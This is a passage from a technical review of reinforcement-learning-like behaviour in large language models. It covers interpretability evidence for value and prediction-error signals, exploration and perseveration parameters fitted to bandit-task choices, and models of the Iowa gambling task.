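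The repetition model did worse than chance. A model with a freely fitted β can always match chance by setting β to zero, so the strength of repetition was presumably fixed in advance, and the result doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to repeat. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency to the learning model. Another rival model would search the prompt for the episode with the highest reward and copy it, which works perfectly in a deterministic task and doesn't require Q.

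They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of the network's 80 blocks, using activations from the token just before each choice. Some of the training data came from versions of the task where the rewards or paths changed halfway through, because such changes produce large temporal-difference errors. Features that tracked immediate rewards and Q-values emerged gradually through the blocks. The best match for the temporal-difference error was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variance. In the example runs, this feature jumped when a reward or path changed unexpectedly, much as the calculated error did.

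Demircan and colleagues then set this one feature to zero before every choice. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like those of the learning model. As a control, they zeroed the feature in the same block that correlated least with the error, and this did not make the choices less consistent with the learning model. Clamping the error feature at −10 substantially weakened later features' correlations with both Q-values and errors. The control is useful but fairly weak, since a feature chosen for its low correlation may do little in this task. A feature that was just as active but unrelated to reward would have been a stricter control.

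### Predicting another agent, and learning without rewards

In the second task, Llama had to predict the next move of a simulated Q-learning agent on a 5-by-5 grid, given a record of the agent's earlier moves and rewards. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +1, and every other move gave −1. Llama predicted the same moves better with true rewards than with random ones, so it was not just memorising sequences. Swapping the plus and minus signs worsened its predictions less than removing the rewards did. This would make sense if Llama used the rewards partly to locate the goal, because the goal's reward differs from the others even when the signs are swapped.

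Features in most blocks matched the watched agent's Q-values better than they matched immediate rewards or the Q-values of an agent trained on random rewards. Zeroing four features with error correlations of at least 0.75 made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while zeroing weakly correlated features in the same blocks had little effect. These correlations are stronger than those in the two-step task, but they concern another agent's expectations. Llama may need to model a learner to predict it, but it may not learn that way when it makes its own choices.

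The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk of 401 words on a hidden network of 15 words in three clusters, and predicted the next word. Temporal-difference learning can also be applied here, to learn a "successor representation": how often each word is likely to come up in the future, with distant visits counting less. Demircan and colleagues compared it with a simpler learner that counts which word follows which:

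| What the features had to match | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Table of counted transitions | 0.49 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.60 |
| Surprise under the counted transitions | 0.18 |

Each word had four neighbours, so the highest possible expected accuracy was 25 per cent. Llama's accuracy was 24.3 per cent, and it fell to 18.9 per cent after the researchers set the best-matching error feature to zero.

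This comparison helps address a concern about the two-step task. An unexpected reward in that task is also unexpected text, and a network trained to predict text might well register surprise of any kind. Surprise was a poor match here, but the comparison doesn't establish how the network learned, because a successor representation can be calculated directly from transition counts, without computing errors. The error also includes the difference between the representations of two successive words, so a network that represents the walk's current and previous positions would match it to some degree.

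The study therefore gives good evidence that values and errors can be decoded from Llama 3 70B, and reasonable evidence that the model uses the error-like features. It does not show that Llama applies the rule in the fitted models. The researchers averaged the error over the last four transitions in the two-step task, partly because this matched the activations well, and over the entire history in the other tasks. They averaged because a transformer can see many past episodes at once. That is sensible, but a learner that goes back over old transitions differs from one that updates only once per outcome.

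### A value direction in Qwen3-8B

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched Qwen3-8B for a general sense of how well things are going. They built 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The player has up to five attempts per paragraph and gets +1 or −1 after each. It discovers the criterion between the second and the sixth paragraph, and from then on it succeeds at the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part to a script so that the researchers could decide when the discovery happened. Qwen3-8B only processed the text.

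For each conversation they took the first paragraph after the discovery and found the word or mark that met the criterion. They averaged Qwen's activations over the tokens after that point, subtracted the average over the tokens before it, and averaged the result over all conversations:

d = average over conversations of (h_after − h_before)

Here h stands for the mean activations in one layer. The value of any other text is how closely its activations point along d.

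On 25 new criteria, the direction from layers 21 and 22 separated tokens before the criterion was met from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a random "after" token scores higher than a random "before" token, so 0.5 is guessing.) This result is weaker than it looks, because "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph and a direction that partly recorded position would also score well.

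The tests on other material do not have this problem. On 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the value just before Qwen judged its own answer separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. The value was lower in solutions where Qwen changed course with a phrase like "Wait", and it dropped at that phrase. In programming problems, it was usually higher for correct code than for code with shuffled lines, but it was less reliable for detecting subtle bugs.

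Steering adds a multiple of d to the activations in layer 21. Positive steering made Qwen say more often that a partial solution would succeed, change course less often and write shorter code with fewer comments. Negative steering had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the solution was incorrect, positive steering lowered the rate of "yes", so the direction doesn't simply make "yes" more likely. This is better evidence that the model uses a representation than zeroing a feature provides, because the behaviour changed in both directions as predicted.

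In a bandit model, each option has its own Q. Qwen's value axis does not quite work this way. When Jiang and colleagues steered the tokens of one option in a list along the value axis, Qwen did not pick that option more often. Steering an option along a separate "boundary" axis raised its selection rate modestly, from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. This axis contrasts the first paragraph after positive feedback with the paragraph that prompted that feedback. The boundary axis is thus closer to Q than the value axis, which tracks Qwen's confidence in what it is already doing.

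Neither result tests the updating rule. A test would need to measure how far the value falls after each −1, and whether it falls less when failure was already likely. The direction comes from a contrast within a single successful paragraph, so it provides no estimate of α.

### Similar signals in other models

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a similar direction with a different method. They trained language models in a maze of emoji, rewarding one emoji and punishing another, and extracted a direction for each outcome. The two directions are nearly opposite. According to Han's summary, *How's it going*, they also track whether answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions are correct, even among answers of equal confidence. Steering with them changes confidence and backtracking in models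 not trained on the maze, so something like a value signal probably exists before the reward training. But the maze training changed the weights, so the experiment is not evidence about how expectations change within a prompt.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, made a bolder comparison with the brain. They trained probes to predict, from a model's activations on a question, whether it would go on to answer correctly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the units in a layer were enough for this prediction, and the researchers call these units "value neurons". They also estimated the chance of success at each point in the reasoning by generating many completions from there, and used a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changed that chance. They call the units this probe relied on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal reward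 prediction errors.

The decoding of values is weaker than the neurons' names suggest. Across four small models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks.

Zeroing the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one early layer of a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters cut its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, but changed its accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four points. Zeroing random units had almost no effect. Mathematics may have suffered more simply because a long calculation has many more places to go wrong than a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call these tests preliminary and note that the chosen units may overlap with those that carry unusually large activations.

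Their prediction error also differs from the one in a bandit task. It measures how a new paragraph changes the chance of solving the current problem, and doesn't involve payouts from earlier trials. A model could track its progress through a calculation well and still learn poorly from a list of wins and losses.

### When a decodable signal gives little control

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A probe trained on activations from late in the model's reasoning predicted how firmly it favoured one move, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline that used the length of the reasoning reached 0.64.

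Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations over a window of up to 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Adding one sentence to the reasoning, saying that the second-choice move was correct, switched the preferred move in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the model was at least 95 per cent sure, and in every case when it was less than 70 per cent sure.

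This result is a good reason not to assume that a signal a probe can decode can also be used to control the model. As Okcu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the signal has no effect on behaviour. The probe measured how decided the model was, whereas the edits were meant to change which move it made. The model could also still use its unaltered reasoning from earlier tokens. The same difficulty applies to a bandit prompt, where the full list of payouts remains available after an edit to any single activation.

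### Other ways to compute a value

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer with suitable weights can do temporal-difference learning, carrying out one update in each layer. Each update uses all the transitions in the prompt together, so learning proceeds from layer to layer rather than from trial to trial. This is closer to the averaged error that matched Llama than to the fitted models' rule, which updates on one outcome at a time.

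The same architecture can also learn from rewards without any expectations. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct weights with which attention, the operation that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, adds up past answers in proportion to their scores:

h_new = h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is the representation of answer i, rᵢ is its score, N is the number of answers and η is a step size. High-scoring answers move the output toward their representations, and the network doesn't need a Q for any option. Subtracting the average score from each rᵢ makes the weights resemble prediction errors, although nothing has been updated.

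They tested the idea in five open models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, using prompts the models had written and the prompts' scores on reading and arithmetic tasks. The higher an earlier prompt had scored, the more its probability rose, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. Attention also correlated with score, most strongly in late layers. But the examples appeared in ascending order of score, so the best one was also the most recent, and a model that favours recent text would show much the same pattern. Shuffling the scores removed the correlation, but if the examples stayed in place, shuffling would also have removed it in a model that favours recent text.

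*Reward Is Enough* found that, of 2,048 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) in Qwen3-32B, 597 attended significantly more to either high-reward or low-reward answers in a writing task. That is 29 per cent, against 5 per cent expected by chance. Reward is therefore at least correlated with what the network attends to, and may affect it. This does not identify the learning rule, because many different rules would need to read rewards.

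Even a network trained specifically for a task may not learn a standard method for it. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. Its strategy matched neither standard value learning nor standard planning with a map. Instead, the transformer stored intermediate results in the tokens of its memory and retrieved them when it had to decide. A language model could similarly store something like a running Q at the end of each line of a bandit history, but none of these studies has shown that one does.

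To test the fitted rule directly, researchers would change the error signal and measure the expectation. If α is 0.2, raising the error signal after one payout by 0.5 should raise the expectation for that machine by 0.1, leave the other machine's expectation unchanged and change the log odds of the next choice by 0.1β. Researchers would have to make the edit at the tokens where the payout appears and prevent the model from recovering the original payout from the text at later tokens.

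### Encoding, updating and selection

Of the three parts, updating has the best internal evidence, though most of it concerns the results of updating rather than the process. Signals that resemble expectations can be decoded in several model families, and steering in Qwen3-8B strongly suggests that the network uses one of them. The evidence for prediction errors is weaker and comes mostly from Llama 3 70B. There is no evidence for the fitted rule itself or for an internal counterpart of α. None of these studies looked for the separate confirmatory and disconfirmatory learning rates that behavioural fits often return.

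There is little evidence on value encoding beyond the gemma-7b regressions, which show only that relative value is decodable. None of the studies above steered such a signal to see whether choices would change. The Llama study calculated prediction errors from raw points, so it could not have detected relative encoding.

There is also little internal evidence on response selection. The boundary axis in Qwen3-8B affects which option the model picks, but no study has found a quantity that acts like β by changing how strictly choices follow expectations. The nearest attempt, *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), studied exploration in an open-ended game of combining elements. A feature in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B correlated at 0.73 with uncertainty about the options, and another in layer 72 correlated at 0.55 with "empowerment", roughly how many further combinations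 an element makes possible. Removing the uncertainty feature made most trials invalid, so the result cannot show whether the feature normally guides exploration.

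## From values to choices: exploration, repetition and position, 2025 to 2026

Recordings of network activity have revealed little about response selection, so most of the evidence on it comes from fits to choices. With a plain softmax, β must account for every choice that the fitted expectations don't explain, including choices made to gather information and choices made out of habit. Two groups have since studied this step more closely and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues in Toronto (*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, 2025) found that language models without a reasoning step chose more randomly than people. Wang and colleagues in Dublin found that language models hardly varied their choices.

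### The terms of the choice rule

A fuller choice rule first gives each option a score:

scoreᵢ = β(Qᵢ + φSᵢ + ρCᵢ) + bFᵢ

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, with each score replacing βQᵢ. S is the agent's uncertainty about an option's average payout, and φ is the bonus for each unit of uncertainty. A positive φ means directed exploration, and a negative φ means the agent avoids options it knows little about. C is 1 for the option chosen last and 0 for the others, so ρ measures perseveration. F is 1 for the option the prompt names first, so b measures position bias. The terms inside the brackets are in reward units, so a ρ of 5 gives the last choice the same advantage as 5 extra points of expected payout.

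*Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* introduced this rule for human choices, without the position term. No group has estimated all four parameters for a language model. Hayes and colleagues estimated β and b, Zhang and colleagues estimated β, φ and ρ, and Wang and colleagues estimated only β. Leaving out the term for a habit distorts the other estimates. For example, perseveration can be mistaken for unequal learning rates.

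### A learner that tracks its uncertainty

To estimate φ, researchers need a value for S on every trial. Zhang and colleagues took it from a Kalman filter, a Bayesian learner that keeps an estimate Q of each option's average payout and a standard deviation S for that estimate. After a payout x, it updates the chosen option in three steps:

α = S² / (S² + σ²)

Q ← Q + α(x − Q)

S² ← (1 − α)S²

Here σ² is the variance of single payouts around the option's average. The second step is the usual prediction-error rule, except that α (the "Kalman gain") is high while the learner is unsure and falls as evidence accumulates.

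In the simpler of the two Toronto tasks, Q starts at 0, S starts at 10 and σ² is 10. If the first machine tried gives 5 points, α is 0.91, Q rises to 4.5 and S drops to 3.0, while the untried machine keeps its starting values. The group estimates for people in this task were β = 0.44, φ = 1.08 and ρ = 1.08. The untried machine therefore gets an uncertainty advantage of about 7.5 points, which outweighs the other machine's 4.5-point lead and 1.1-point repetition bonus combined. Under the model, a typical person switches with a probability of 0.70.

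The filter has no free parameters in these fits, so they assume that all agents learn in the same ideal way and take payouts at face value. If a language model learned slowly, or encoded payouts relative to each other, the difference would show up in the estimates of β, φ or ρ.

For two options, researchers also use a probit regression:

P(choose 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the softmax does. V is Q₁ − Q₂, the relative uncertainty RU is S₁ − S₂, and the total uncertainty TU is √(S₁² + S₂²). *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* explains that the rule combines two standard algorithms. It is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm when w₃ = 0, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimate. It is Thompson sampling when w₂ = 0, which draws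 a random guess for each option from the learner's beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. Under Thompson sampling, choices are noisy while total uncertainty is high and follow the estimates more closely as it falls, a change that a softmax with a fixed β can't represent.

### Two machines and ten rounds

In the simpler task, each player chose between two machines for ten rounds. The machines' average payouts came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and stayed constant during a game. The human data came from 45 people who had each played 20 games in an earlier study. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 games for each language model and setting between March and August 2025. The prompt described the model as "a real human agent" and listed its past choices and rewards.

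They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in two conditions, with either an instruction to answer with only a number or an invitation to think out loud first. They also tested o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning off and on, and DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons. In the table, arrows lead from less thinking to more. Regret is the total number of points lost by not always playing the better machine.

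| Agent | β | φ | ρ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.29 | −0.26 → 0.11 | 0.59 → −0.10 | 13.5 → 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 → 0.30 | −0.11 → 1.67 | 1.10 → 1.94 | 11.0 → 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 → 0.32 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 0.52 → 2.02 | 10.9 → 16.6 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 → 0.42 | 1.20 → 2.56 | 3.91 → 4.64 | 11.9 → 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 2.41 → 0.24 | 19.7 → 15.7 |
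| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 4.72 | 14.0 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 14.7 |

Thinking raised β and φ in all five comparisons. The models that answered at once had a φ near zero, so they showed almost no directed exploration, as Binz and Schulz had found for GPT-3. After the 5-point payout in the example, under the fitted model, GPT-4o-mini would try the other machine with a probability of 0.19 if it answers at once. DeepSeek-R1 would try it almost every time, and even after a first payout of 20 points the probability would be 0.80.

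The low values of β may have a cause other than the more random exploration that Zhang and colleagues infer from them. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose the machine with the higher average so far in 90 or 91 per cent of rounds when they answered at once, and people did so in 89 per cent. When people chose the other machine, it was often the more uncertain one, so φ accounts for many of these choices and β can be high. The language models chose the machine with the lower average about as often, but the fitted terms don't explain those choices. Position bias is one possible explanation. The machines were always labelled 1 and 2, and the fits had no b, so a bias towards either label would have lowered β.

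In the probit fits, people's noise also changed during a game. Their weight on the value difference, w₁ + w₃/TU, was 0.23 after one play of each machine and would rise to 0.30 after one play of one machine and eight of the other. For DeepSeek-V3 answering at once, the weight would fall from 0.19 to 0.13, so the evidence would count for less as it became more reliable. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the weight would rise from 0.15 to 0.20, as it does in people. A separate model, which estimates how quickly exploratory noise shrinks with more plays of an option, gave a similar result. The noise of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly shrank.

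More exploration did not mean better results. Thinking raised the regret of Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The two machines' mean rewards differ by 11.3 points on average, so a player who tries each machine once and then always picks the better one has an expected regret of 11.3. A player can do better by staying with a first machine that gives a high reward, but a player with a φ of 2 or 3 checks the other machine anyway. Ten rounds leave little time to make up for the points lost by checking. When Zhang and colleagues extended the game to 300 rounds, the models with advanced reasoning came close to the regret of the UCB algorithm.

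### Four machines whose payouts drift

The second task had four machines and 300 rounds. The machines' average payouts started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and then drifted at random, with a weak pull toward 50, so a player had to keep checking machines that had paid poorly before. The comparison group was the 31 people from *Dopaminergic modulation*, who had played the task after taking a placebo. Each language model played 15 runs per setting.

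For this task, the Kalman filter also moves every Q 1.64 per cent of the way toward 50 between rounds, and the uncertainty about a machine grows while the player does not choose it.

| Agent | β | φ | ρ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.17 | 0.88 | 5.45 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 → 0.04 | −7.98 → −10.46 | 6.56 → 2.40 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.08 → 0.10 | −6.06 → −2.76 | 10.93 → 0.73 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
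| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 → 0.09 | −4.42 → −3.46 | −0.53 → 0.82 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 0.07 → 0.10 | −6.56 → −4.19 | 12.08 → −3.69 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 → 0.11 | −4.19 → −2.93 | 4.64 → −2.06 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.14 | −2.46 | −2.01 | 1,532 |
| UCB algorithm | 0.06 | −9.98 | −2.49 | 2,308 |

Thinking now lowered regret in all five comparisons and brought Gemini 2.0 Flash's regret down to the human level. But φ was negative for every language model in every setting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to explore in a directed way in more complex environments.

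The last row of the table casts doubt on this interpretation. The UCB algorithm explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty, but its fitted φ is about −10, probably because the algorithm and the Kalman filter assign uncertainty to different machines. UCB treats payouts as stable, so its estimate for a machine that once paid 20 points is still 20 many rounds later. The Kalman filter accounts for drift, so after 100 rounds without a play its estimate for that machine is about 44 points, with high uncertainty. UCB's continued avoidance of the machine then looks like a strong dislike of uncertainty.

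A language model that treats the old payouts in its prompt as still current would get a negative φ for the same reason. The prompt for this task did not say that payouts drift. The language models' rate of choosing the best-looking machine also peaked near round 50, as UCB's did, while people's stayed fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues think that the models committed too early because they treated rewards as fixed. That would be a wrong belief about the task, which belongs to the updating step, but the fit can account for it only through the selection terms.

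The comparison of randomness also depends on which terms the cognitive model includes. With all three terms, β is lower for every language model than for people, so the language models' choices appear more random. With β alone, their choices appear less random than people's in nine of the eleven combinations of language model and setting, where β is higher than the human value of 0.16.

Accounting for perseveration also changes the human estimates in this task, raising φ from 0.16 without a repetition term to 0.88 with one. The machine a person played last is usually the one they are surest about, so a habit of repeating it looks like an aversion to uncertainty. *Dopaminergic modulation* also reports that adding the repetition term made φ easier to interpret.

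Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated agents and recovered the parameters well, but the agents had human-like parameter values, so the test doesn't cover a φ of −5. They also fitted the model to an algorithm that picks at random some of the time and otherwise picks the machine with the highest estimated value. As the share of random picks rose from 10 to 90 per cent, β fell from 0.11 to 0.01, as expected, but φ rose from −4.5 to 27, even though the algorithm doesn't use uncertainty. Part of the problem is that the choices determine the product βφ, and dividing it by a tiny β to get φ magnifies any error. The estimates of φ are therefore reasonably informative in the two-machine task, where UCB's was positive, and much less informative in the drifting task.

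The scale of φ is also uncertain. *Dopaminergic modulation* gives 4 and 2.8 as the standard deviations of the payout noise and the drift, whereas Zhang and colleagues give the same numbers as variances. If they used them as variances in the fit, S is too small and φ too large, but the sign of φ should be unaffected.

### Three switches in a hundred losses

Wang and colleagues used a simpler task and found much more uniform behaviour. In one condition, both planets gave a reward on 25 per cent of visits, so there was nothing to gain from preferring either. In the other, one planet gave a reward on 75 per cent of visits and the other on 25 per cent. They tested three language models, each with four combinations of sampling temperature and top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

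When the two planets were equally rewarding and the temperature was zero, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3 per cent of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. In at least 90 per cent of each model's runs, one planet received four fifths or more of the visits. The favourite differed between runs. At a temperature of 1 with the lower top-p, DeepSeek visited each planet half of the time on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. Almost every run began with Planet X, which was named first, so many must have moved to Planet Y and stayed there. A habit of choosing by position can't explain this alone, and early losses on X probably had some effect.

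The fitted model had one learning rate, α, and one β. The group estimates of α were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones, while β stayed near its upper limit of 5 in almost every setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. They attribute the high β estimates to "genuine over-determinism" rather than to the limit. But in their outlook they say that adding perseveration, answers in the wrong format or uncertainty to the fitted model may show whether these estimates reflect over-determinism or a misspecified model.

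### What the limit on β does to the estimates

The second of these remarks is the better guide. The model codes rewards as 1 and 0 and starts both expectations at 0. With equal planets, the expectation for a planet that the agent keeps visiting hovers around 0.25. If the other planet is still at 0 and β is 5, the probability of staying is

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) = 0.78

The fitted model would thus leave its planet on about 22 per cent of trials, while DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 left theirs after 3 per cent of losses. The model would need a β of about 14 to stay 97 per cent of the time with an expectation of 0.25. The limit matters less with unequal planets, because an expectation of 0.75 gives a 0.98 probability of staying.

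Fitting β requires an upper limit or a prior, because a run that always picks the option with the higher fitted expectation has no finite best β. Zhang and colleagues also set an upper limit, of 10, but their rewards were in points and their estimates stayed below 0.7. When rewards are between 0 and 1, a limit of 5 is low enough to determine the estimate.

Fixing β at 5 also affects α. If an agent visits the same planet on all 100 trials regardless of reward, the model can make these choices likely only by keeping the planet's expectation high and steady. With a large α, the expectation falls close to zero after a few losses in a row, while with a very small α it takes too long to rise from its starting value. Averaged over possible reward sequences, the best compromise is an α of roughly 0.13 for a planet that gives a reward 25 per cent of the time and 0.24 for one that does so 75 per cent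 of the time. Both values lie well inside the ranges that Wang and colleagues report, and they reproduce the increase from one condition to the other.

Fitting an agent that learns nothing would give about the same estimates as fitting these language models, so the fits can't support the claim that the language models learn slowly. A perseveration bonus could explain the rare switching equally well. If it added 3.5 to the score of the last choice, an agent with no expectations would repeat its last choice 97 per cent of the time.

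The behaviour is not in doubt, since the switching rates don't depend on any fitted model. It is still unclear how much of the rigidity comes from strict choice between expectations and how much from repetition. Wang and colleagues have published the data from every run, so other researchers could refit them with a higher limit and with ρ and b added. However, the position bias would be hard to estimate because Planet X was always the first option.

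### Why a higher sampling temperature is not exploration

Raising the sampling temperature makes a rigid language model choose unlikely options more often, whether or not exploring them is useful. The temperature T divides all the token scores by the same number. If the model gives Planet X a probability of 0.99 and Planet Y 0.01 at T = 1, the probability of Y rises to 0.09 at T = 2. Given the same scores, the increase is the same in round 3 as in round 98, and the same whether the model has visited Y once or forty times. Exploration is useful when an option is uncertain and enough rounds remain to use what the player learns, and T depends on neither. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also notes that temperature sampling does not systematically encourage deep exploration.

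Exploration does not require randomness either. The UCB algorithm uses randomness only to break ties, and a language model at a temperature of zero could follow the same rule.

People's random exploration changes with the situation, unlike a fixed temperature. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, analysed the choices of 1,392 people in the Horizon Task, where people choose more randomly when more free choices remain. Their choices also became more predictable towards the end of the game. To test whether the extra randomness is only a pattern that a simple choice model misses, Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the choices. The networks that were given the participant's identity fitted better than the simple model, but they predicted only 76 per cent of choices correctly in long games, compared with 82 per cent in short ones.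 The extra randomness therefore seems to be mostly real, and people produce more of it when it is useful.

Temperature has consistently changed little of substance in experiments with language models. Zhang and colleagues varied it for the models without built-in reasoning and found no systematic change in β, φ or ρ. In the Dublin study, the clearest effect was on Gemini-2.5 with unequal planets. At a temperature of 2, the model switched after 51 per cent of losses but also after 32 per cent of wins, and its average number of rewards fell from 74 to 50. Most of the fall came from visiting the better planet on just 65 per cent of trials, which by itself lowers the expected number of rewards to 57.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 per cent of all answers.

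Some researchers use temperature to drive exploration. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a method that tunes it to imitate Thompson sampling. This could work if an outside program lowered the temperature as evidence accumulated, but then that program would be regulating the exploration, rather than the model. The survey also warns that exploration driven purely by language can be unstable when rewards are noisy or there are many options.

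### Early commitment in newer tests

The same rigidity appears when a language model chooses which peer should answer a question. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. The prompt showed each peer's record so far. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, in many runs the worse one. The UCB algorithm mostly favoured the better peer.

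Picking the worse peer is weak evidence of a fault in a model, because the task is hard. Even a player who gave each peer 25 questions would see the better one ahead only about three quarters of the time. Settling on the worse peer also means just five fewer correct answers in 50 rounds. The models stopped testing early, when they had seen far too little to tell the peers apart, and this is stronger evidence of a fault.

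Thinking models often write that they intend to explore. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested whether they then do so, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose batches of experiments in ten steps from seven chemical and biological datasets with between 301 and about 159,000 candidates. Akke and colleagues then fitted a choice model with one weight for a candidate's predicted value and one for its uncertainty, which correspond to β and βφ. A separate statistical model supplied the predicted values and uncertainties.

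The language models avoided uncertain candidates, even with reasoning. Their proposals also stayed unusually close to candidates already listed in the prompt. Yet 92 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned exploration. A second language model rated how strongly each text expressed an intention to explore. These ratings did not correlate with how rare or novel the chosen candidates were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. Explicitly instructing the models to explore changed none of these measures.

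This is better evidence of uncertainty avoidance than the negative φ in the drifting task. The payoffs in these datasets don't drift, so a wrong belief about drift can't produce the result, and the distance from earlier candidates doesn't depend on the statistical model. The result also fits the finding in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) that extended reasoning improves how models use evidence much more than how they gather it.

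Akke and colleagues trace the problem to the history in the prompt. They gave the models a tool that ran the statistical model, which made them choose somewhat more uncertain candidates. When the researchers also removed the list of past results, the models explored about as much as Thompson sampling does, and their stated intentions matched their choices more closely. Without the history, though, a model has to rely on the tool, which can recommend uncertain candidates by itself, so some of the restored exploration may come from the tool. A bandit task would allow a cleaner test, in which the prompt replaces the list of rounds with each machine's average payout and number of plays. Choi and colleagues showed their models a running record of this kind, and the models still committed early, so removing the list may not be enough.

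## Losses and forgetting: the Iowa gambling task, 2025 to 2026

Models of the Iowa gambling task, which Yechiam and colleagues used to compare patient groups, have the same three steps but use different functions for them. Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015), in *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks*, describe such models as attempts to separate motivational, cognitive and response processes, which roughly match value encoding, updating and selection. Two groups have since fitted such models to both people and language models, and the groups disagree about whether people or language models forget faster.

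### Two bad decks and two good ones

The player starts with a loan of 2,000 dollars and usually draws 100 cards from the four decks. Hu, Shen and Dai (2023), in *Strategy switching in a sequence of decisions*, give the classic payoffs:

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on every card | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Losses in ten cards | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Size of a loss | 150 to 350 | 1,250 | 25 to 75 | 250 |
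| Net result of ten cards | −250 | −250 | +250 | +250 |

Decks A and B look better until the losses add up. With deck B that can take a while, because only one card in ten carries a loss. The usual score is the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B.

### A gain and an equal loss

The prospect valence learning model with decay has four parameters. Its encoding step turns the net outcome x of a card into

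v(x) = x^ρ for a gain, and v(x) = −λ|x|^ρ for a loss

Here ρ is outcome sensitivity (in the choice rule for exploration it stood for the repetition bonus). It works like the exponent that Marks and Vollberg fitted to ratings of wins and losses, so the closer ρ is to 0, the less the size of an outcome matters. The loss aversion parameter λ is above 1 if a loss weighs more than an equal gain.

In the updating step, all four expectations shrink, and the chosen deck then receives the new value:

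Q ← κQ + v for the chosen deck

Q ← κQ for the other three

The retention factor κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of an expectation that carries over to the next round. Response selection uses a softmax with β = 3^c − 1, where c is a consistency parameter.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, λ = 2, κ = 0.8 and c = 0.5, which makes β about 0.73. Money is counted in hundreds of dollars, and every expectation starts at 0. A card with a net gain of 4 has a value of 2, so the deck's expectation rises to 2 and the agent picks it again with probability 0.59. If the next card loses 4, its value is −4. The expectation becomes 0.8 × 2 − 4 = −2.4, and the probability drops to 0.05. The agent has broken even on the two cards but now strongly avoids the deck.

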